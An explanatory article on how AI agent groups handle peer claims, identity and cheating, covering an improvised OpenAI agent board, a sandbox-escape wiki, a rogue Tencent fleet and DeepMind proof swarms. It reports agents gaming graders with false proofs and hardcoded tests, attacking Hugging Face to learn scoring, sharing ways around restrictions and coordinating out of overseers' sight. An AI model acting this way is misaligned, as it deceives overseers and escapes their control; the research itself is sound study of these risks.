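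The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with two sets of instructions and two sets of tools. No agent edited the test in the 104 episodes with a colleague's example, but three did in the 52 episodes with the forged permission. Sol made two of these edits in the seven episodes where it had a full set of programming tools. In the seven where its tools were more restricted, it considered the edit once but never made it. Gemini made the third edit and reversed it on its next turn, and Fable made none.

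Most of the agents had instructions saying that a colleague's behaviour never counts as permission, which made the example easy to dismiss. Agents without that clause still made no edits in 30 episodes. Forged authority plausibly had a greater effect, but the evidence is only three edits. A reported edit is also a fairly weak form of peer pressure, since no colleague urged the agent to do the same or voted for it.

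Zhang also put groups of three agents on a shared message board, with no scripted claims. When one agent posted a diagnosis pointing to a particular line of code, the others usually inspected the code before endorsing the diagnosis. Teams that mixed the three models identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams running only on Sol. Zhang attributes the mixed teams' higher rate to the models' different habits, since Sol often found the problem, Fable stated the rule and reported upwards, and Gemini checked.

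These agents look much less gullible than those in the conformity tests. They ran on newer models, and a colleague's claim about a line of code is easy to check. However, nobody planted false claims on the boards, so the runs show that agents often check their colleagues' posts, but not whether they would have caught a false one.

### Which explanation fits?

Agents may accept false claims because training makes them helpful and agreeable, so they look for consensus. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* suggests this as a partial cause but says it remains untested. A direct test would compare a model with a version of itself from before that training. All 23 of Hussain and Nielbo's models had been through instruction training of this general kind, but their conformity on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%, so such training does not make all models equally compliant.

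Agents may also read a peer's post as an instruction, since posts and instructions reach the model in the same stream of text. This could explain why agents on Microsoft's platform forwarded a harmful request. Zhang's experiment comes closest to testing this. The forbidden edit stayed the same while the message changed from a colleague's example to an apparent permission, and only the permission led to any edits. But this explanation can't account for most of the conformity results, because the peers in those experiments only stated answers, and they persuaded less when they sounded more certain.

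Shared training might also make a peer's mistakes look plausible. Models built in similar ways tend to make the same errors, so an agent may not notice when a peer's answer is wrong. Soffer and colleagues tested a related idea by telling models that their peers came from the same family. Conformity rose from 13.3% to 16.4%, which could be due to chance, although the effect was clearer when they left out one unusual model. However, they varied the label on the peers, not the kind of mistake the peers made. Hussain and Nielbo chose the wrong answers in their multiple-choice tests by an arbitrary rule, and models still adopted them, so conformity does not require shared errors. To find out whether shared errors increase conformity, researchers could compare arbitrary errors with those that models from the same family tend to make.

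The best-supported explanation is that models defer to their peers when they cannot check an answer themselves. This fits the pattern across subjects, the finding that reasoning helps when a model can derive the answer, and perhaps the careful behaviour on Zhang's boards. Some of this deference is sensible, because an agent with no evidence of its own should give weight to four peers who agree if they reached their answers separately.

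Uncertainty does not fully explain why agents accept false claims, because models also abandoned answers they had already defended against one peer. It also cannot explain why the same wrong answer was about four times as persuasive from a Blue majority as from a Green one. Anthropic concludes that all the models it tested understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but were not disposed to act on this unless prompted.

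## How do agents check who is speaking?

An agent that can't check a claim may still judge it by its source, but only if it knows who the source is. The fullest record of agents working on this problem comes from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had improvised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access over six days and could remove non-public information from what they published.

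Many of the agents had impossible tasks on a test of hacking skill, and they used the board to look for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

### Names taken from tasks

Nobody issued accounts on the board, so each agent chose a name and wrote it into its messages. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task arrived and chose a similar name to distinguish itself from its predecessor. Wijk and colleagues print this name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld the rest. The new agent introduced itself as an exact duplicate with a larger remaining budget and asked for the other agent's notes. PHASEONE10841 sent them and handed over its work. In the reasoning that Wijk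 and colleagues quote, PHASEONE10841 did not ask whether the newcomer's claim was true.

The agents' names were easy to confuse. Three agents called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F, presumably because they shared a task. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, so their writing probably gave few clues to which agent was speaking. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

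Names mattered more as the agents organised themselves. The agents addressed nearly 25,000 messages to particular peers, and some created mailboxes, which were folders named after an agent where others could leave messages. Agents could see from a mailbox's name who should read its contents, but not who had written them. The first mailbox stayed empty. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and the practice then spread by imitation.

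The agents also developed words for managing shared resources. An "owner" controlled a resource, HOLD was a request to leave it alone, VETO blocked a proposed action, and GO approved one. A reader can test a claim without knowing who wrote it, but has to know whether a HOLD came from the owner or a stranger to decide whether to obey it.

The system worked well when a shared file belonging to an agent that Wijk and colleagues call B disappeared and B did not respond. Its teammate D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only one agent could write the file. D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D. Another agent was less careful and gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan before going ahead. A third found that somebody had changed its work despite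 a HOLD, and could not tell whether the change was careless or malicious.

### An impersonation by accident

At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent told a peer that it had posted under the peer's name by mistake. It blamed "handle confusion" and said the post had set off a response it had not intended. Another agent reasoned, "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone," and considered that a message might be a deliberate fake.

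The confession settled the matter only because the impersonator was honest; an infiltrator would have kept quiet. The confession was also an ordinary post, so any agent could have written it under any name.

An agent using the name CDA23 then announced that, because of the impersonation, future GO orders would need a signature. It signed this message and posted the key needed to verify it. Wijk and colleagues did not find this agent's transcript, so its motive is known only from its posts.

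### How the signatures worked

The agents used Ed25519, a common method for signing digital messages. It works as follows:

1. An agent generates a private key, a large random number that it keeps secret, and computes a public key from it. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.
2. The agent posts the public key on the board beside its name.
3. To sign a message, the agent runs a program that combines the private key with the exact text and produces a signature, a string of 64 bytes. The agent posts the signature at the end of the message.
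4. A reader runs another program on the text, the signature and the public key. It reports a match only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

The mathematics uses points on a curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a number, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. Let B be a point that everyone knows, and let a be the signer's secret number. The public key is the point A = aB. To sign a message M, the signer computes a one-time secret number r and the point R = rB. It then computes h by putting R, A and M through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that changes unpredictably if the text changes at all. Finally, the signer computes s = r + ha. The signature consists of R and s.

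The reader doesn't know r or a, but can compute h from public information and check whether sB = R + hA. The two sides are equal for a genuine signature because sB = (r + ha)B = rB + haB = R + hA. If someone changes one letter of the message, h changes and the equation fails. A forger would need the secret number a to sign a different message.

Signatures suit a board whose members join and leave. A reader can check a signed order even if its author has stopped running, and can pass the order on to others with the signature attached.

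### What a key proves

A valid signature shows that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. If that key has appeared under the name CDA23 since the morning, a reader knows that this is the same CDA23 as before. That was enough to deal with the accident on 13 July, because an agent that posted under CDA23's name by mistake would not have had CDA23's private key, and anyone who checked the signature would have noticed.

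Wijk and colleagues point out that the scheme had no root of trust beyond the first claim to a name, an arrangement security engineers call "trust on first use". The key therefore does not show who CDA23 is. If an impostor had posted a key as CDA23 before the real agent did, the impostor's messages would have passed the check and the real agent's would have failed. The scheme also cannot stop a single agent from claiming several names, each with its own key, as in a Sybil attack.

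CDA23's key also gave it no authority over anyone else's work. Another agent could repost an old GO after circumstances had changed, and the signature would still be valid, because the format that Wijk and colleagues describe consists only of the message text and the signature. Signers can prevent this by including a time or serial number in the text, if readers check it.

A secret can also identify an agent only while it stays secret. Moltbook, the social network for agents, briefly exposed its login credentials in early 2026. Gizmodo reported that the flaw let an outsider post, comment and deal with other agents while posing as someone else's agent. Those other agents would have seen the right account name, and any record of good behaviour attached to it would have misled them.

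### Who actually checked

Some agents used the new signatures as intended. Two more signed messages followed CDA23's policy, one with a plan that included a request for some agents to hold and one with a question. An agent that had verified the policy message also verified these two. At about 08:00, roughly an hour after the confession, it announced that the signatures were valid, approved a next step and said it was holding its own work. Another agent copied the idea and decided to reserve its key for important GO messages and acknowledgements, but it had to solve several software problems before it could sign anything.

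At least one agent skipped the check. It considered verifying the signature on a message about a script, noted that the message appeared to be signed by a peer called FreshX, and ran the script. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. Any agent can type a string that looks like a signature, so the unchecked signature gave no more protection than an ordinary name. It may have given less, because the agent told others that a signed order existed when nobody in that exchange had established this.

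By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted public keys and together sent 429 signed messages, about 0.7% of the roughly 63,000 non-file messages that the investigators could classify for the whole period. This percentage understates how quickly signing spread, because it began on the last day of the period and many agents had stopped running early on 12 July. Agents that rediscovered the board later sent many more signed messages, but the investigation did not cover those dates.

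The counts measure only signing. Wijk and colleagues don't report what share of signed messages anyone verified, whether any forgery failed the check, or how many unsigned orders agents obeyed. They call the scheme "effective", but also say that agents may not have followed it reliably. "Effective" fits the mathematics better than it fits what is known of the agents' behaviour.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents on the board. They warn that these helpers made errors and may have exaggerated how well the agents on the board coordinated. The evidence for the signing scheme is less affected, because the keys and signed messages are on record.

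### A false belief that peers confirmed

While some agents were learning to check names, much of the board mistakenly believed that OpenAI would have a scorer read their transcripts and fail anyone who had found the answer in a way the test did not intend. They got this idea from the research paper that describes the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had apparently not implemented such a check. Agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of founding the board, but they spent days preparing for the check instead.

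The belief passed from agent to agent. PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their answers, and the successor built its plans around this. The successor generally tended to trust its predecessor. After reading the notes, it reasoned that it did not need to inspect a certain piece of code because its predecessor had already confirmed that someone had. Other agents sincerely tried to protect newcomers by warning them not to view the worked-out answers, because they thought doing so would leave an incriminating trace. As far as anyone knows, these warnings did not protect anyone.

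*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) studies the incident as a case of how crowds communicate when their usual channels are closed. The paper relies on published accounts because OpenAI has not released the full transcripts. Simon argues that the agents' agreement about the scorer added no evidence, because each confirmation relied on the same document or on another agent that had accepted it. A signature could show who had repeated the claim, but not whether anyone had observed the check.

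Simon draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1967 that a belief counts as knowledge only if the fact that makes it true helped cause it. If one agent sees a file and tells another about it, the second agent's belief traces back to the file. The belief about transcripts, however, traced back only to a description of what a scorer might do.

The agents on the board handled claims better when they could test them. One agent suggested a way to calculate the answers in advance, and another verified the method against a real answer from its own task and reported a match. The agents also tried to explain why their working environments sometimes restarted. An early theory was that memory shortages caused the restarts, but it lost support when many agents reported restarts without a shortage. One agent confidently predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, but the prediction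 failed and others quickly rejected it.

The agents could watch restarts happen, but they had normally stopped running by the time their work was graded. Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished, and recovered part of a command the scorer used. This was real evidence, but it didn't show whether anyone would read the transcripts. The contrast between restarts and grading fits the pattern in conformity tests, where models defer most when they can't work out the answer themselves. It rests on a few episodes, though, and Simon notes that the public record doesn't show how often agents challenged a false claim instead of adopting it.

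Simon also suggests that better authentication might sometimes help a false belief spread, because readers may trust a claim more when it has a reliable name on it. In an earlier study of WhatsApp messages during a kidnapping in Israel, Simon found that one rumour gained credibility because it was worded like a statement from the military spokesperson. Nobody has tested whether signatures have this effect on agents. Researchers could do so by giving agents the same false claim with and without a valid signature and comparing how often they accept it.

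Simon argues that coordination, accuracy and authorisation are separate achievements, and the July agents illustrate the difference. A signed GO could come from the agent it named and prevent two teams from interfering with each other, but still rest on a false belief about the scorer and approve something OpenAI had forbidden.

### Thousands of names on a wiki

A few weeks earlier, another group of agents had been writing to each other, apparently without ever developing a way to prove identity. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki, mostly from June 2026, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the wiki to pool answers to timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and to share ways around their restrictions. The investigators think this group was probably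 separate from the one on the July board.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts appeared under 3,700 names. That is about five posts per name, which gives a reader little history to judge by. The number of agents is unknown, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Any visitor could have typed such a name, so it doesn't prove that the poster came from OpenAI.

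The investigators had better evidence than the posts because they could see the wiki's visitor records. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned on only two days, in early July. collusion.wiki infers that OpenAI discovered the activity and intervened. The agents could not see the visitor records, so they may have had only their peers' names to tell them who was speaking.

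The agents knew that names could be faked. Ars Technica reports that some of their posts discussed ways to impersonate the wiki's moderators. It is unclear whether they also worried about fake peers, because the investigators could read only the posts, not the agents' reasoning. The agents may also have had less need for signatures because they mainly exchanged answers and techniques, which a reader could test. In one case, an agent posted a technique and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked. On the July board, by contrast, agents were issuing orders about shared resources, and obeying a forged GO to test it could do the damage that a check was meant to prevent.

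### Is this still the same agent?

Unlike agents that meet for a few days, agents that run for months can build up a history with each other, but they then have to know whether today's colleague is the one they dealt with last week. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six such agents, which ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned tasks. Each had its own memory, accounts and budget, and would stop running if it used up its budget.

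The agents became more careful after some mistakes. One agent, liv, received an unsolicited email containing an access key for an online service and ran a command with the key before checking whether the sender was legitimate. Another, sami, built a small game largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment. Neither mistake did serious damage, but the agents began to record a trust level for each contact and to check results instead of relying on what people told them. When one agent exposed a fraudulent site offering paid work, the others were warned about it.

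A trust level applies to a name, so it is only as reliable as the agent's ability to recognise who is using that name. The agents were especially concerned about people who prompt a model by hand and present its output as the work of an independent agent. Sami proposed a three-part "proof of life", which the others adopted. A candidate needs a credential earned by passing an authentication process without human help, a continuous record of running on its own budget, and signatures from established agents that recognise it as a continuing peer.

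The signatures form a web of trust, in which members vouch for one another without needing a central authority. The agents sign a hash of a peer's memory, a fingerprint of its stored files. This ties the peer's identity to its recorded past as well as to a key. That makes sense for these agents, which are built on OpenClaw and, like Doug and Mira, rely on their files for memory between sessions.

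The scheme requires more than the signatures on the July board did, because peers have to vouch for a history that an impostor would need to imitate. As with any vouching system, a few dishonest or careless members could still admit impostors. A hash can show whether files have changed, but not whether their contents are true. If someone copies the files and the key to another computer, both copies can produce the same proof.

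Masumori and colleagues don't report testing whether the proof would have kept out an impostor or wrongly excluded a genuine agent. People also played a larger part than the description may suggest, creating accounts, repairing failures and making changes that the agents requested. They told the agents that they were "artificial life" and removed an instruction against pursuing self-preservation, which may partly explain the agents' interest in proving continuity. Liv's email and the trust levels that followed are better evidence of agents learning from experience.

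A study by Masumori and colleagues suggests that agents shouldn't rely on recognising each other's writing. It measured how well an agent's output distinguished it from the others. The six agents grew more distinct over time in self-directed work, but the measure stayed near zero in their Discord conversations, even though they ran on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The measure reflects topic more than style, but an impostor that discussed the usual topics would probably not have stood out.

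### An outsider contacts a fleet

*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes how working agents treated a stranger. The researchers had been tracking a large group of agents that ran on Tencent's cloud platform and tried to answer questions about places in China, bypassing a mapping service's protections to get the data. On 4 October 2026, while the agents were still active, the researchers published a preliminary report. They then noticed a message suggesting that some of the agents had read it.

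The researchers responded by adding text to the report that people would not see but an agent fetching the page would. In it, they offered to pass requests for web data to another agent that could operate a computer, but they actually ran the service themselves with the help of a Claude agent. They believe this was the first time outsiders had communicated with a rogue fleet while it was running.

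On 7 October, the researchers asked an agent that had used the service which model it was and whether it was in contact with others. It replied within seven minutes but answered neither question. It said that it was an automated research agent and that its operator was verifying a public fact about the entrances to a tourist site. The researchers later sent the map data the agent had requested and asked for technical details of the system it was running on.

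The agent thanked the outsider and said that the data matched what it had obtained through an independent channel. It described its environment in general terms, including that it ran in a restricted Tencent sandbox, but refused to list processes or network settings for security reasons. It did not ask who was running the service. That was reasonable for a map fact it could confirm elsewhere, but less prudent when it was deciding what to reveal about itself.

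This is one published exchange, and the only evidence that the agent had checked the data is its own statement. Eicher and colleagues found no sign that the agents coordinated, so the case can't show how a group would have discussed a stranger or passed on a warning.

The researchers also had trouble establishing whom they were talking to. Some agents in the fleet called themselves Claude, but Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken. A model can misstate its identity without lying, for instance because it learned the name from its training text. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), Tencent, the operator, said on 16 October that the agents were being used to evaluate third-party models. The researchers had not learned this by asking the agents.

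### What identity standards verify

Technical standards for agent identity mostly provide an outside party that connects a key to someone, which the July board lacked. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a "card" with its name, provider, skills and address, and the provider can sign the card. A valid signature shows that the holder of the provider's key issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent has the skills listed. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal developed through the Internet Engineering Task Force, software signs its requests to websites. The website looks up the public key on the operator's domain, which shows which operator is responsible for the visit, but not why the agent came or whether someone has hijacked it.

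Other standards deal with permission. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, bases its authorisation on OAuth, a system that many websites use. An OAuth token shows a service that a user or organisation has allowed a program to do certain things for a limited time. Like Alice's approval of refunds, it does not show whether a particular action is justified.

The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for verifiable credentials covers more general statements, such as that an agent belongs to a company. A reader can confirm who issued the statement and that it is unaltered, but then has to decide whether to believe the issuer. On the July board, every agent would have passed a check of company membership, because they all belonged to OpenAI. To tell CDA23 from the other agents, they would have needed a separate credential for each run, issued by OpenAI rather than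 by the agents themselves.

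## What do agents do when their peers cheat?

Even when agents can reliably identify one another, they still have to decide what to do when one of them cheats. The most detailed record of agents facing this problem is *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Paglieri and five colleagues published in September 2026. It describes a Google DeepMind experiment that was meant to study how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics.

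### A hundred agents and a weak grader

The group's 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 472* that the conjectures ranged from simple problems to hard classical theorems and unsolved problems. The technology site tbreak reports that each agent had a randomly chosen mathematical persona, and that the instructions described the agents as peers at a scientific conference.

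The agents could post on a public board, message each other directly and read a shared library. The system added every proof that an automatic grader accepted to the library. Agents could also send bug reports and grievances through a private feedback channel, which they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read it during the run. Their instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the grader would detect any cheat and give it "zero credit". The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that each problem locked permanently to the first agent whose proof the grader accepted.

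Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file. The grader also had to check that this statement was still the original conjecture, but its checks were weak. An agent could keep the wording of a conjecture but change its meaning, so that Lean would accept a proof of something trivial.

In the first 57 minutes of the run, from 11:18 to 12:15 UTC, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems, presumably the easier ones. An agent called prover-theta then ran into a bug that made the grader misread its answer. While working around the bug, it noticed the larger flaw and recorded it in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. Within 27 minutes, agents had used false proofs to get credit for the other 34 problems.

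Agents that searched the library for good techniques found Prover-theta's false proofs, worked out how they functioned and copied the method into their own notes, without Prover-theta having to persuade them. Later, agents also passed the method on in messages. An agent wary of a peer's word should look for confirmation from a third party, and the grader's acceptance of the proofs seemed to provide it.

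### Who cheated and who objected

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups by how they behaved once the flaw was in use.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the instruction, used the flaw and shared false proofs as templates |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and resisted, for example by warning peers, filing reports or boycotting the task |
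| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed the flaw |

Not every agent that filed a complaint was a whistleblower. The agents prover-zeta and prover-iota sent the organisers technical proposals for fixing the grader, but they also took part in the cheating.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 cheated (37%) and 24 refused. The cheaters were 14% of the whole group, but most of the other agents never faced the choice. Nine of the cheaters, the exploiters, ignored the rule from the start. The other 29 agents that knew about the flaw initially held back, and five of them later cheated.

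Prover-beta examined the proofs in the library and concluded they were false. It wrote to three peers that "we have been swindled" and added, "That's why you can't understand their math, there is no math!" The second remark suggests that some of those peers had been trying to learn from the false proofs. Prover-beta then filed reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheaters, and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until they restored integrity.

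Prover-rho checked the flaw more directly by building its own test file. It confirmed that the flaw worked, without relying on a peer's word or the library's record of accepted proofs, and did not submit the result. It then reported the flaw to the organisers, posted "This conference is a sham!" on the public board, saved a note about the flaw in its memory and quit. Its post also said that all the problems had already been solved by cheating, so the warning came too late to prevent it.

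Prover-phi noticed that the proofs made no mathematical sense. It demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems.

Boycotting and quitting are odd ways to resist in this setting, because an honest agent that stops work only rids the cheaters of a competitor. Such a protest can succeed only if somebody with power over the cheaters notices it.

### Why honest agents converted

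Some agents stopped believing the warning. Prover-mu at first feared losing credit, but after seeing its peers' false proofs pass, it concluded that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". It was right that the grader would not detect the cheat, but the instruction still required genuine proofs despite the weak enforcement.

Honest work was also no longer worthwhile, because an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and lose the problem to a cheater that had put in a fraction of the effort. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" and gave up after they repeatedly took problems it was working on. Prover-zeta wrote of an "ethical dilemma", then cheated faster as fewer problems remained.

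The library also made cheating easy because it contained working examples. The DeepMind run can't show which of these influences mattered most, since the converts were exposed to them all at once. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated some of them in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The rules forbade agents to bypass the tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code.

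Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To test whether agents were responding to the approval or the code, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its recorded outcome. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% of agents cheated. With an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Approval therefore makes agents more likely to copy a cheat, but many will copy working code without it.

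Agents can learn what the system will accept without a peer. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told in a sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Team members with an empty record who weren't told this cheated in 4 of 68. Prover-mu similarly used its peers' results as evidence of what the grader would accept.

Vaid also showed some agents six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated, compared with none of those shown an empty record. Seeing honest teammates fail therefore encourages some cheating, but much less than seeing a cheat succeed. Vaid's agents were not competing for problems, so cheating can spread without DeepMind's locking rule, although the rule may well have made it spread faster.

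A peer can also influence others by describing what it did, without showing any code. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) gave 420 teams of three agents similar impossible tasks and added a scripted fourth member to each team. This member either announced that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained this in its report, or said nothing. Agents cheated 66.2% of the time after the cheater's message, 55.7% after the honest one and 62.9% when the fourth member was silent.

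The seven models behind these averages differed widely. The two Claude models never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol always did, and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed most in response to its peer, cheating 78.3% of the time with a silent peer, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one. Timing explains part of the difference between models. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had already written code that passed the faulty test before the scripted peer spoke, and it never read the message.

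Some agents adopted the peer's excuse along with its behaviour. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal after the cheater's message, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent peer. They often described it as a custom of their own team. An agent running on Kimi K3 wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although its only evidence was a single message from a peer.

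The scripted message used by Ozer and colleagues had a much smaller average effect than the accepted code in Vaid's records. Vaid's agents could see a working solution marked as approved, while Ozer's had only a colleague's account, and several of Ozer's models had starting rates that left no room for an effect. Zhang's agents, most of which were told not to treat a colleague's behaviour as permission, never followed a colleague's bad example. But when Vaid added a note saying that the record only described what teammates had done, GPT-4.1 agents still cheated 80% of the time, down from 86%. A disclaimer may therefore be too weak when agents can see a working cheat, at least for an older model.

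### Why the objections failed

The whistleblowers in DeepMind's run could see the false proofs but had no way to stop them. Nobody read their complaints until the run was over, and no agent could dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. tbreak quotes the researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". That description is fair to the 24 whistleblowers but generous to the group as a whole, since more than a third of the agents that knew about the flaw used it.

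The whistleblowers in DeepMind's run also objected only after the grader had accepted the false proofs, which probably made their warnings less effective. Vaid had an honest agent post a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After reading it, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without any label, compared with 82% if the record marked the cheat as accepted.

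The number of warnings and where they appeared also affected how many agents cheated. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents saw an unlabelled record containing one cheat. Without a warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to two. But a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect: 78 of 84 agents cheated with the note, compared with 81 without it. Prover-beta's private messages reached three agents in a group of 100. Every agent could read Prover-rho's post, but those absorbed in their own proofs may not have looked at the board.

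Agents that object to cheating may still avoid confronting the cheater. In the 140 teams of Ozer and colleagues that had a cheating peer, 332 of 420 agents read the cheater's message, but agents in only 9 teams posted anything. Two agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 replied to the cheater and urged it to tell its user. The Claude models mostly raised the cheating in their final reports. Between 87% and 97% of their reports mentioned it, compared with 0% to 20% for the other models. Agents posted so little partly because their instructions forbade them to discuss their tasks with each other. DeepMind, by contrast, had told its agents to collaborate, and its whistleblowers wrote to both their peers and the organisers.

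Closing the shared channels would have slowed the cheating, but also hidden the false proofs from the agents that exposed them. Paglieri and colleagues want groups to have graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes, which DeepMind tried in a December 2026 follow-up covered in EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). They argue that repairing graders alone leads to an endless chase that favors the cheaters. But a grader that compared the meaning of each submission with the original conjecture would have rejected these false proofs before they entered the library.

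### What one run can show

The timeline and the tally of cheaters and whistleblowers come from one run that nobody had designed as a test of honesty. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The agents shared one model and one library, and a single agent's discovery set off everything that followed, so their behaviour doesn't amount to 100 separate observations. If prover-theta had reported the flaw instead of using it, the run might have produced hardly any cheats.

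Other models might also have behaved differently. In Vaid's experiments, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 86% cheated when it contained one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These rankings may not hold in other settings or for other model versions. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

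The spread of cheating through shared work is the best-supported part of DeepMind's account, because Vaid reproduced it with other models and tasks. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, but not whether that code had been accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

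How long the effect lasts is less clear. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Prover-theta's note to future runs might be more dangerous than these notes because it recorded a flaw that would still work on the next problem.

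Personas may have contributed to the split. Prover-theta and prover-rho had the same model and core instructions, so their differences must come from their personas, what each had read and done, or chance. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) found that even one sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents removed themselves from a simulated fishing community from 2.5% to 91%. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, whose profile asked it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 penalties and carried on.

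Those instructions directly concerned cheating, whereas a mathematical speciality gives an agent no obvious reason to cheat or to object. The agents' shared conference setting may have had more influence. It made a false proof look like academic fraud, and prover-rho complained about the "conference" as an indignant delegate might. Researchers could test both ideas by giving the same personas to different agents in repeated runs, and by removing the conference from the instructions.

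Some agents may have objected because they thought they were in a test and someone was judging their honesty. Prover-phi supposed that the organisers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web calls this guess correct but also reports that nobody set out to test whether the agents would cheat, so prover-phi was apparently wrong about the purpose. Suspecting a test could also lead an agent to ignore the rules, if it thinks nothing is at stake.

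Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. Agents in those teams reported the cheating peer 31.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% in the other teams, a difference that could be due to chance. They also cheated slightly less, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The similar reporting rates are mild evidence that agents don't report cheating only because they think someone is watching. But an announced auditor differs from an agent's private suspicion that it is being tested, and the auditor was supposed to read only the chat. A more direct approach would compare how often cheaters and whistleblowers mentioned a possible test in their reasoning before they acted.

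## Can a group punish dishonest members without punishing honest ones?

The whistleblowers in Google DeepMind's first experiment could expose false proofs but could not remove them. A second experiment, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, let agents remove them. According to EconoTimes, it again involved 100 agents and 71 Lean conjectures, and most agents ran on the newer models Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations in 37 conditions.

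When the agents could impose sanctions and faced no large dishonest coalition, they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agent. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. Without sanctions, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. The first experiment had a similar rate, with 34 of 71 accepted proofs (48%) false.

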